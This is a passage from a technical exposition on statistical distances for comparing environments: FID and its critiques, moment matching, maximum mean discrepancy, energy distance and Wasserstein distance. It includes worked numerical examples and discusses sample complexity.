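The most widely used moment distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score image generators. It compares generated images with real ones using 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A lower score means a closer match, which researchers usually treat as a sign of better images.

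Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, criticised both FID's formula and its features. To test the formula, they started with four normal distributions lying exactly on top of a reference distribution in two dimensions, then moved the four apart in stages while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet formula gave 0.0 at all seven stages, whereas MMD increased at every step.

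They also ran three normality tests on Inception features from 30,000 photographs in the COCO collection, and all three rejected normality with p-values of virtually zero. Samples that large expose even slight departures from normality, so the tests don't show how far off the resulting distance is.

They also compared FID with human judgement, which bears more directly on how people use the score. They made a worse version of a text-to-image model, Muse, by stopping its refinement early. Raters compared the two models' images for 1,633 prompts, with three raters per pair. A majority preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%, but the shortened model had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40. In another experiment, the researchers converted the full model's images into compressed codes and replaced about a fifth of the codes with random ones. The resulting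 images were visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

The rater study suggests that something other than the Gaussian fit caused at least part of these failures. The Kernel Inception Distance, which applies MMD to the same Inception features and fits no Gaussian, also favoured the shortened model. CMMD, the replacement that Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, agreed with the raters, but it changed both the distance and the features. It applies MMD to features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions.

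Like the mean distance, FID has a sampling bias. In one experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the score needed more than 20,000 images to become reliable. Chong and Forsyth had already shown that the bias depends on the generator, so changing the number of images can change which of two generators ranks higher. They proposed computing the score at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an unlimited sample. Extrapolating didn't help with Muse, where the extrapolated scores were 20.16 for the full model and 17.19 for the shortened one.

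In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) explain a similar reversal. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more refinement steps improves its images according to a model of human preferences, yet raises FID against COCO. They split the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions among the features, and found that one direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted for two thirds of the increase. With more steps, the generator's average picture moved towards the simple end, away from COCO's busy photographs. The better images were further from the reference, so the mistake was to treat that distance as a measure of quality. This may not explain the Muse result, since they studied a different generator.

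*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the score still depends on the reference images when MMD replaces the Fréchet formula or when DINOv2 features replace Inception features.

### What researchers use now

FID is still widely used despite the criticism. Lee and Kim call the Fréchet distance a de facto standard, and *M3-Score* (2026) describes FID as the most frequently reported metric in medical image synthesis. Some researchers have moved to CMMD, which *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls the modern standard for perceptual quality. But that paper treats CMMD as only a partial reference, because CMMD penalises the extra variety that the paper's method is meant to produce.

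Others keep the Fréchet formula and change the network. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports a DINOv2 version alongside ordinary FID. According to *The FID Lottery* (2026), DINOv2 scores are roughly ten times as large as ordinary FID scores for images of the same quality.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) address the problem of scale by dividing the distance from generated images to the training images by the distance from held-out real images to the same training images. They average this ratio over six networks, so the held-out images score exactly 1. One of their generators has an FID of 0.77, lower than the 1.68 of the held-out images, but its average ratio is 1.89. In a separate comparison, people still preferred real images to those from the best generator tested. The same ratio can give distances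 between environments a natural unit, with a second sample from P in place of the held-out images, but it still uses only means and covariances.

### What a finite list of moments leaves open

Every distance in this section compares a finite list of averages, and different environments can have the same averages. "Reshaped" has the same first three moments as P (0, 1 and 0), but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3. Any distance that uses only the first three moments is exactly 0 for this pair, however large the samples.

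Comparing the fourth moment as well detects the difference in this case, but not in every case. Suppose Q produces 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as those of a standard normal distribution, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15. In general, a distribution on k points, with suitable points and probabilities, can match the first 2k − 1 moments of the normal distribution, yet its total variation distance from P is always 1. "Reshaped" is the case k = 2.

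Total variation is always 1 between isolated points and a smooth curve, so it may overstate the difference in the three-point example. But the Kolmogorov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below a threshold, is still 1/3 in that example. Zellinger and colleagues cite Lindsay and Basak for the general result that the Kolmogorov distance can be very large between distributions with finitely many equal moments.

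One response is to use a kernel, which can in effect compare infinitely many moments at once. Another is to ask which environments a finite list of moments uniquely determines.

### When similar moments guarantee similar environments

Zellinger and colleagues prove that close moments imply close distributions if both densities are smooth and nearly as spread out as their moments allow. They measure closeness by the L1 difference, ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, which is twice the total variation and limits how much a classifier's error can change. Their bound is

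∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx ≤ √(2C) × M + √(8ε), with C = 2e^((3m−1)/2)

M is the sum of the absolute differences between each feature's moments under P and Q, up to order m. Each moment is the average of a Legendre polynomial, scaled so that its square averages 1 when the feature is uniformly distributed. The bound applies only if M is at most 1 / (2C(m + 1)).

Of all the densities that share a given list of moments, the maximum-entropy density is the most spread out, with no structure beyond what the moments require. The theorem requires the entropy of p to be within ε nats of the maximum for its moments, and likewise for q. Each density then differs from its maximum-entropy counterpart by at most √(2ε), and adding the two errors gives √(8ε). The other term bounds the difference between the two maximum-entropy densities.

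Showing that this entropy condition fails is easier than showing that it holds. With moments taken one feature at a time, the maximum-entropy density always has independent features, so any dependence between features adds to ε. If two roughly normal features have a correlation of 0.1, that alone adds about 0.005 nats to ε and raises the bound by 0.2. The L1 difference can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. Correlations are easy to check, but ruling out every other kind of structure requires estimating the entropy of the full distribution, which is impractical with hundreds of features.

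The theorem also requires the logarithm of the density p(x) to stay between −(3m − 6)/2 and (3m − 6)/2. With m = 5, the density must lie between about 0.011 and 90 everywhere in the range, so every combination of feature values in that range must be possible. With m = 2, both limits are 0, so only the uniform distribution qualifies. The requirement becomes severe in high dimensions because the log-densities of independent features add up. With 768 such features and m = 5, the log-density of each feature can differ from uniform by only about 0.006 on average. A histogram can reveal a feature that breaks this limit, but no sample can prove that the density is positive in a region with no observations.

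The remaining condition, smoothness, limits the size of the m-th derivative of each feature's log-density, which rules out narrow spikes and sudden jumps. Zellinger and colleagues show why entropy alone is not enough, using two normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1 that have equal variances and different means. Both are exactly maximum-entropy, so ε = 0. But if the means are 0.5000 and 0.5001 and the standard deviation is 0.00001, the distributions barely overlap even though their moments are almost equal. A practitioner can't verify smoothness from a sample, since a density with spikes between the observed values could have produced the same data. The assumption has to rest on knowledge of how the features arise, for example that noise was added to them on purpose.

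Even when all the conditions hold, the moments must match closely. With m = 5, C is about 2,193 and M must be at most 0.000038, so a single feature's mean can differ by no more than about a hundred-thousandth of its range. Zellinger and colleagues' worked example, which has five features and uses sharper constants, requires 6.3 billion situations from each environment for a guarantee that holds with probability 0.8.

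Matching moments can still be useful in training. Zellinger reports that networks trained to match moments across environments often outperformed methods that use stronger notions of similarity. Those results come from measuring accuracy on benchmarks, and an evaluator who finds a small moment distance would need the same kind of evidence before concluding that a system will work in Q.

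## Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages over a class of functions much larger than a finite list of moments. The analyst picks this class by choosing a kernel. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed the form most researchers now use.

### From a kernel to a distance

The most common kernel, the Gaussian, scores the similarity of two situations x and y as

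k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between x and y. The bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With h = 1, two identical situations score 1, two situations one unit apart score 0.61, and two situations three units apart score 0.01.

The kernel also defines the class of functions. For a fixed situation z, k(z, t) is a function of t, shaped like a bump centred on z. Weighted sums of such bumps, f(t) = sum of aᵢ k(zᵢ, t), and the limits of these sums make up a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The size of f is given by

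‖f‖² = sum over i and j of aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A kernel is valid if this sum is never negative. MMD is the mean-difference distance over all functions of size at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel, these functions stay between −1 and 1, and their values at x and y differ by at most √(2 − 2k(x, y)). For h = 1, their values at two situations 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1.

Finding the function with the largest gap takes little work, because the space has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, and the inner product of f with the bump at x is simply f(x). Let μ_P be the average of the bumps at situations from P:

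μ_P(t) = E_P k(x, t)

This function is the mean embedding of P. Averaging f(x) over P gives E_P f = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, so

E_P f − E_Q f = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩

Among functions of size 1, the one that points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q makes this largest, and the largest value is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. Squaring that length and expanding it gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent situations from P, and y and y′ are independent situations from Q. MMD is therefore large when situations resemble others from their own environment more than they resemble situations from the other environment.

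Simple kernels give familiar distances. If k(x, y) multiplies matching features and adds up the products, μ_P amounts to the list of feature means and MMD is the raw mean distance. If k is 1 for two situations in the same category and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the two environments' category probabilities. For the day-and-night camera, MMD is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. This kernel treats a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, which may be a poor choice if the rare category is the dangerous one. Pearson's chi-squared statistic gives rare categories more weight because it divides each squared difference by the probability expected for that category.

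### A calculation on five points

Suppose a sensor gives the readings 0, 1 and 2 in P, and 2 and 3 in Q. To estimate MMD² with n situations from P and m from Q, the analyst replaces each expectation with an average over pairs. The unbiased estimator leaves out pairs that match a situation with itself:

MMD²ᵤ = [1 / n(n − 1)] × sum over i ≠ j of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / m(m − 1)] × sum over i ≠ j of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / nm] × sum over i, j of k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

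The biased estimator includes those self-pairs, and divides by n² and m² instead. With h = 1, the five readings give:

| Estimator | Average within P | Average within Q | Average across | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.449 | 0.607 | 0.416 | 0.224 |
| Biased | 0.633 | 0.803 | 0.416 | 0.605 |

Self-pairs raise the estimate because every situation is perfectly similar to itself. For two identical environments, the biased estimator with a Gaussian kernel has expected value (1/n + 1/m) × (1 − E k(x, x′)). With 100 situations from each of two standard normal environments and h = 1, this is 0.0085, or an MMD of about 0.09. Dropping the self-pairs is the same correction as the one for the mean distance, and with the product kernel the two formulas are identical.

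Like the corrected mean distance, the unbiased estimate can be negative. If the readings from Q had been 0.5 and 1.5, between the readings from P, the average similarity across the samples would have been 0.697, the unbiased estimate −0.337 and the biased estimate 0.043.

The function with the largest gap is called the witness function. Up to scale, its value at t is the average similarity of t to the sample from P, minus its average similarity to the sample from Q. For the original five readings, it is 0.51 at 0, 0.37 at 1, −0.22 at 2 and −0.55 at 3. Its average is 0.217 over the readings from P and −0.387 over those from Q. The gap between these averages is 0.605, which is the biased MMD². Dividing the function by its size, 0.778, makes the gap 0.778, which is the MMD.

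The witness function helps an analyst see where two environments differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It was negative in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. An engineer comparing driving footage from two environments could look at the frames where the function has its most extreme values.

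The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, reaching about 200 million with 10,000 situations from each environment. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster estimator, which takes two situations at a time from each sample, computes k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁), and averages the results. This needs only 20,000 comparisons and can run on a data stream without storing it, but the estimate is noisier. They recommend the full version when data are scarce and the faster one when data are plentiful. *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead uses the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel from a subset of the points.

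### Kernels that can distinguish any two environments

A kernel is characteristic if different environments always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P equals Q. Gaussian kernels are characteristic for lists of numbers. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because its MMD compares only first and second moments, which are the same for "reshaped" and P.

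For kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, there is a simple way to see which ones are characteristic. MMD² can be written as

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ s(w) |Φ_P(w) − Φ_Q(w)|² dw

where Φ_P(w) combines the averages of the waves cos(wx) and sin(wx) under P. Together, these averages at every frequency w determine the distribution. The weight s(w) comes from the kernel. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (2009) proves that a bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when the support of s is the whole range of frequencies, so that no band has zero weight. For a Gaussian kernel, s(w) is proportional to exp(−h²w²/2), which is never zero but falls quickly. *Gaussian mixture models in Hilbert spaces via kernel methods* (2026) compares it to a low-pass filter, which keeps broad differences and smooths out fine ones.

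Vega and Greiner (2022), in *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, use MMD to align two sets of measurements that differ by an unknown linear transformation. Matching the means and covariances still leaves an unknown rotation or reflection, so they search for the one that minimises MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The search may not find the best solution. Even a perfect match between the inputs can pair one class in P with the other class in Q, and a classifier trained on P would then do badly in Q. A few labelled examples from Q help to avoid this.

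With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is nonzero whenever two distributions differ, but a finite sample may still not reveal the difference. Suppose Q has density p(x)(1 + sin 5x), which adds ripples about 1.26 apart to the bell curve of P. Total variation is 0.32, but with h = 1 the MMD is only 0.008, so MMD² is about 0.00007. For two identical standard normal environments, the unbiased estimate of MMD² has a standard deviation of about 0.77/n with n situations from each. At n = 10,000, this chance variation is slightly larger than the true MMD² between P and Q. If the ripples are half as far apart, total variation stays the same, but the MMD drops to about 0.00000003. It would take roughly 10¹⁵ situations from each environment to reduce the chance variation to the size of the new MMD².

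No other test can avoid this problem completely. Gretton and colleagues construct Q by drawing m² situations from P and giving each the same probability. A sample of m from Q that contains no repeats is an ordinary sample from P, so no test could tell the difference. They say this happens with probability above 63%, although the exact product for m = 100 is about 61%. Building Q from more situations brings the probability as close to 1 as one likes. If P is continuous, the total variation distance between P and this Q is always 1. A test can therefore be guaranteed to detect a difference at a fixed sample size only under some assumption about what the difference looks like.

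### What the bandwidth changes

The three toy comparisons show how much the bandwidth matters. Each entry is the exact MMD for a Gaussian kernel, with no sampling error.

| Q | h = 0.1 | h = 1 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.092 | 0.217 | 0.049 |
| Reshaped | 0.670 | 0.209 | 0.00008 |
| Rare new inputs | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |

At h = 1, "shifted" and "reshaped" have about the same MMD from P. At h = 10, the MMD for "shifted" is almost 600 times that for "reshaped". When h is much larger than the distances d between situations, the kernel is close to 1 − d²/(2h²), so MMD is close to the difference in means divided by h. For "shifted", this is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. "Reshaped" has the same mean and variance as P, so only tiny higher-order terms contribute to its MMD.

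A very narrow kernel treats nearly all distinct situations as unrelated. This helps MMD detect the difference in "reshaped", where Q keeps repeating the same two values, but it makes the distance for "shifted" small. The distance for "rare new inputs" barely changes with h because only a thousandth of the probability is different. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most √2 times total variation, which limits the distance in this case to 0.0014.

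By the same inequality, an MMD of 0.217 implies that total variation is at least 0.153, whatever the bandwidth. But a small MMD doesn't imply a small total variation, as "reshaped" at h = 10 shows.

MMD values from different bandwidths are not comparable, either as distances or as evidence of a difference. With 100 situations from each environment, MMD² for "shifted" is about six times its typical chance variation at h = 1 and almost nine times at h = 10, even though the MMD is smaller at h = 10. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fixing the bandwidth in advance for each type of text. It compares human writing with text from seven language models, using 67 grammatical features and five types of text, such as conversation and news. All the models were further from the human texts than two human samples typically were from each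 other. Which model came closest depended on the type of text, and larger models were not consistently closer.

### Choosing the kernel

The usual way to choose h is the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between situations in the two samples combined. Gretton and colleagues describe it as a compromise, since the sample MMD approaches zero as h becomes very small or very large. For both "shifted" and "reshaped", the heuristic gives a bandwidth of about 1, which works well.

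The median distance reflects the overall spread of the data, so the heuristic can fail when the environments differ on a finer scale. For the first rippled example, it gives a bandwidth of about 1, and 10,000 situations from each environment were not enough to reveal the difference. With h = 0.2, the MMD would be 0.21 instead of 0.008, and 100 situations from each would usually be enough.

An analyst can also learn the kernel from data. Feng Liu and colleagues introduced a deep-kernel method in 2020, in which a neural network turns each situation into features and a kernel compares them. They train the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which makes the test more likely to detect a real difference. They train on one part of the data and test on the rest, because a flexible network can find some way to separate any two finite samples. The median heuristic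 chooses the kernel using the same sample it tests, but Gretton and colleagues found that this made little difference in practice. A learned kernel is fitted to one pair of environments, so its MMD can't rank that pair against others.

Combining several kernels avoids having to pick one. Averaging the kernels also averages their MMD² values, so the kernel with the largest value dominates, even if another gives better evidence. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) instead combines the estimates with a Mahalanobis distance, which gives noisier ones less weight. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) also includes kernels computed with quantum circuits in the combination.

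### Energy distance

Energy distance has no bandwidth to choose. It uses average distances instead of average similarities:

ED(P, Q) = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Energy distance is a special case of MMD². With the kernel k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖), the ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ terms cancel, and MMD² is half the energy distance. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes the general correspondence between kernels and distances, which others had proved. If the average distances are finite, energy distance is zero only when the environments are identical.

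In the toy comparisons, energy distance is 0.140 for "shifted", 0.205 for "reshaped" and 0.000019 for "rare new inputs". If the rare value were 100 instead of 10, the energy distance for "rare new inputs" would be about ten times as large, while the Gaussian MMD at h = 1 would hardly change. This sensitivity is useful if more extreme inputs are more dangerous. Energy distance, like the raw mean distance, depends on units.

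### Estimation error and the number of features

MMD has an error bound that doesn't depend on the number of features. Gretton and colleagues prove that, if the kernel lies between 0 and K, the biased estimate of MMD differs from the true value by more than

2(√(K/n) + √(K/m)) + ε

with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²nm / 2K(n + m)). For a Gaussian kernel, K is 1. With n situations from each environment, the estimate is then within 7.84/√n of the truth with probability at least 95%. That is 0.078 for 10,000 situations, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 24,600. The actual error is often much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible pair of environments.

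Reddi and colleagues argue that how well MMD works depends on the number of features, because estimating a distance accurately is different from deciding whether it is zero. If the true distance shrinks as features are added, an estimation error that stays the same size can hide it. The test then loses power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference.

Whether the test loses power as features are added depends on how the difference between P and Q changes. Suppose P has independent standard normal features and Q differs only in its mean. Some earlier simulations shifted the mean of every feature by 1, so each new feature added evidence of a difference. Reddi and colleagues consider a comparison fair only if the KL divergence stays constant as features are added, which happens when only one feature's mean is shifted.

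The table applies their formula to "shifted" with extra features that are the same in both environments. Total variation stays at 0.197 throughout. The bandwidth is √(2d) for d features, which is close to the median heuristic's choice when d is large. The last column is the true MMD² divided by the standard deviation its unbiased estimate would have if the environments were identical, with 100 situations from each.

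| Features | MMD | MMD² relative to chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.209 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 0.0099 | 0.32 |

The test loses power because the ratio in the last column falls, roughly as 1/√d once d is large, as it does for the corrected mean distance. The fall in MMD doesn't explain the loss by itself, because the chance variation also falls. For example, halving every kernel value would halve MMD² without changing the outcome of any test. If h stays at 1, the MMD with 768 features is about 10⁻⁹².

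In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, the test's power fell with the number of features at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic did best for normal distributions that differed in one mean, but wider kernels did better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. They do not claim that these results hold in general.

MMD can still work with thousands of features when many of them change. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in healthy and cancerous tissue, using 25 samples from each group and 12,600 measurements per sample. Their two more sensitive MMD tests missed the difference in about 1% of repetitions, while a multivariate t-test missed it every time. MMD is much worse at detecting a shift in only one or two sensors out of hundreds.

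A change in every feature can still be hard to detect if the means and overall spread stay the same. Suppose P has 768 independent standard normal features and Q "reshapes" every feature by replacing it with +1 or −1 at random. With h = √(2d), the MMD is about 0.00006. We would need more than seven million situations from each environment to reduce the chance variation to the size of the true MMD². With so many features, nearly all pairs of situations are about the same distance apart, and the kernel is almost a straight line over that narrow range, so it behaves like the wide kernel in the one-feature example.

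One remedy is to apply a Gaussian kernel with h = 1 to each feature separately and average the 768 results. The MMD is then 0.209, the same as for a single reshaped feature. Like CMD, this kernel would miss a change that affects only how features occur together. Similarly, according to *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), a distance-based test of whether two long lists of features are independent has almost no power when the lists are related nonlinearly but their individual features are uncorrelated.

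## Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. It needs no kernel or bandwidth. Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, when he asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least carrying, and computer scientists still call it the earth mover's distance.

### Transport plans and functions of slope at most 1

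A transport plan γ specifies how much probability goes from each situation x to each situation y. The amounts leaving x must add up to its probability under P, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to its probability under Q. If d(x, y) is the distance between two situations, then

W(P, Q) = min over plans γ of E_γ d(x, y)

Monge's version required all the probability at x to move to a single destination, which is sometimes impossible. For example, if P always produces 0 and Q produces −1 or +1 with equal probability, half of the probability at 0 has to move to −1 and half to +1. Leonid Kantorovich allowed such splitting in 1942.

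By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, this equals the largest gap in averages over functions whose slope is at most 1:

W(P, Q) = sup over f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) of E_P f − E_Q f

For any such f and any plan, the gap E_P f − E_Q f equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the plan. Since f(x) − f(y) is at most d(x, y), the gap is at most the average of d(x, y) over the plan.

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) proves that the largest difference in means over functions with slope at most 1 equals the minimum transport cost. The proof starts from the general duality theorem that the minimum cost equals the largest value of E_P f + E_Q g over pairs of functions with f(x) + g(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. For a given f, the best g(y) is the smallest value of d(x, y) − f(x) over all x, and this g always has slope at most 1. The best f for such a g is −g,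 so the sum becomes E_Q g − E_P g and only g is left to choose.

### Sorting and matching in one dimension

When each situation is a single number and the samples are the same size, the best plan pairs the values in sorted order, and the distance is the average gap between paired values. Suppose a sensor gives the readings 7, 0 and 3 in P, and 5, 2 and 4 in Q. Sorted, these are 0, 3, 7 and 2, 4, 5. The gaps are 2, 1 and 2, so the distance is 5/3, or about 1.67. The sample means differ by only about 0.33, because some values move up and others move down, and these changes partly cancel.

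The function f(t) = |t − 4|, whose slope is never steeper than 1, shows that no plan does better. Its average is 8/3 over the readings from P and 1 over those from Q, so the difference between these averages is also 5/3.

For samples of different sizes, or for whole distributions, the formula is

W(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt

where F_P(t) is the probability of a value no greater than t. Any plan must carry at least |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| across the point t, and matching in order carries no more than that. For the five readings used to illustrate MMD (0, 1 and 2 in P, 2 and 3 in Q), the integral is 1/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.5.

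The formula gives these values for the toy comparisons:

| Q | Wasserstein distance | A best plan | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | Move every value up by 0.5 | 0.197 |
| Reshaped | about 0.54 | Move negative values to −1 and positive values to +1 | 1 |
| Rare new inputs | about 0.01 | Move a thousandth of the probability to 10 | 0.001 |

If the rare value were 1,000 instead of 10, the distance for "rare new inputs" would be about 1, larger than the other two, even though 99.9% of situations would be unchanged. This effect is limited when no two situations are more than D apart, because the Wasserstein distance is then at most D times total variation, as Chewi and colleagues prove.

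Some researchers use the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared distance moved, which gives more weight to long moves. It is still 0.5 for "shifted" but rises to about 0.21 for "rare new inputs". The average squared distance for "rare new inputs" is about 0.044, roughly 18 times the Fréchet distance of 0.0024, which uses only means and covariances.

### Units and the ground distance

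The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the ground distance d. If "shifted" describes temperatures in degrees, the environments are 0.5 degrees apart. If a car's braking distance changes by at most 2 metres per degree, its average braking distance differs by at most 1 metre between the two environments. There is no such limit for a failure that starts at a threshold. If P always produces 0 and Q always produces 0.01, a system that fails above 0.005 goes from never failing to always failing.

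With several features, the engineer has to decide how much a difference in each one counts relative to the others. Suppose the test bench is always at 20 degrees in full light, site A is always at 10 degrees in full light, and site B is always at 20 degrees in darkness. If temperature is in degrees and brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, A is 10 units from the test bench and B is 1 unit away. If the engineer divides temperatures by 20, A is 0.5 units away and B, still 1 unit away, is farther.

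At one extreme, d is 0 for identical situations and 1 for all other pairs. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is the total variation distance, as Chewi and colleagues note.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows how a ground distance can suit one kind of shift and not another. If an attacker changes each image by less than ε, the attacked images are within ε of the originals in Wasserstein distance, even if the two sets have no image in common. But a vision system trained on cows in grass may later be used on images of cows on beaches, which have very different pixels. Assuming that Q is within a small Wasserstein distance of P, measured in pixels, would therefore cover the attack but not the change of background.

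### Environments that do not overlap

In the earlier single-value examples, the Wasserstein distance kept growing after total variation had reached 1. The table compares P with normal distributions of variance 1 and increasing means. These always overlap with P, but the overlap is negligible once the mean reaches 10.

| Mean of Q | Total variation | MMD (h = 1) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
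| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.217 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.750 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 1.066 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 1.075 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.075 | 100 |

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) makes the same comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that levels off at log 2.

The difference also matters when environments move closer together. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, gives an example in which P and Q are spread along two parallel lines a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer. Total variation is 1 until the lines coincide, when it drops to 0. An engineer who is making a simulator more realistic could see progress in the Wasserstein distance long before total variation changed.

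### The price in samples

In practice, an analyst computes the distance between samples from the two environments. If both samples have size n, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, and standard algorithms find such a matching in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. Estimation is a harder problem than computation, because with many features the sample distance can be far from the true distance between the environments.

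Chewi and colleagues show how the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and its source distribution shrinks as n grows, for d features that each lie between 0 and 1. The distance falls like n^(−1/2) when d = 1, like √(log n / n) when d = 2, and like n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more. No better rate is possible in general. At these rates, halving the expected distance takes 8 times as much data in 3 dimensions, about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as much in 10 dimensions, and about 10²³¹ times as much in 768 dimensions.

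A sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Turning the environment's distribution into the sample's means moving each bit of probability at least as far as the nearest sampled situation. If situations are uniform over a 10-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average distance to the nearest sampled point is at least 0.41 with 1,000 points and at least 0.21 with a million.

Two samples from the same environment are, on average, at least as far apart as one sample is from its source. Two samples of 1,000 from this cube will therefore measure at least 0.41 apart on average, although the true distance is 0. By comparison, shifting every situation by 0.1 would produce a true distance of only 0.1. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that the distance from a sample to its source stays close to its expected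 value, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues seemed to contradict this in 2009 when they wrote that their estimators of the Wasserstein distance and MMD "are not affected by the dimensionality of the data", but that is true only of the computation. Their method solves a linear programme that uses only the distances between pairs of situations, so once those are known, its size doesn't depend on the number of features. The accuracy of the Wasserstein estimate does depend on it. The same paper derives the n^(−1/d) rate for d above 2 and notes that large dimensions need more samples. In its simulations with 250 situations from each environment, the estimate had a large bias when d was large. The paper also correctly proves that the estimate eventually converges on a bounded space, but this doesn't mean it converges quickly.

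Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that computing the distance between the samples is nearly the best possible method in high dimensions, unless the problem has some simpler structure. If P and Q differ only within a few directions, an estimator can use that to avoid the slow rate, but they conjecture that no such estimator is fast enough to run in practice.

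The error may fall faster on real data than on the uniform cube. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of features. If embeddings with 768 numbers all lie on a 5-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about 32 times the data. The rate can also change with the sample size. When situations form a few tight clusters, the error falls quickly at first, as the estimates of how common each cluster is improve, and then slows down once it is about as small as the clusters. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) extends some of its bounds from independent samples to Markov chains, in which each situation depends on the one before.

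### Sliced versions

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the slow rate by solving only one-dimensional problems. An analyst picks a random direction, projects every situation onto it, and sorts and matches the projected values to get a distance. The sliced distance is the average of these distances over many random directions. The max-sliced distance instead uses the direction that gives the largest distance.

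*Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance and the max-Sliced 1-Wasserstein* (2022) reports that the sample complexity of both distances does not depend on dimension. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) proves fast rates for log-concave distributions, a class that includes the normal, but the constants in those rates depend on dimension. It also links robust estimation of the sliced distance to robust estimation of a mean, so existing methods for limiting the influence of corrupted records also apply to the sliced distance.

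The sliced distance no longer measures how far whole situations have to move, because each direction uses its own matching. Projection can't increase distances, so a large sliced distance implies a large Wasserstein distance, but the Wasserstein distance can also be large when the sliced distance is small. Suppose P has 768 independent standard normal features and Q is the same except that one feature is shifted by 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5, but the sliced distance is about 0.014, because most directions are nearly at right angles to the shift. The sliced distance between two samples of 100 situations from identical environments would typically be about 0.18, and each sample would need about 16,000 situations to bring that down to 0.014.

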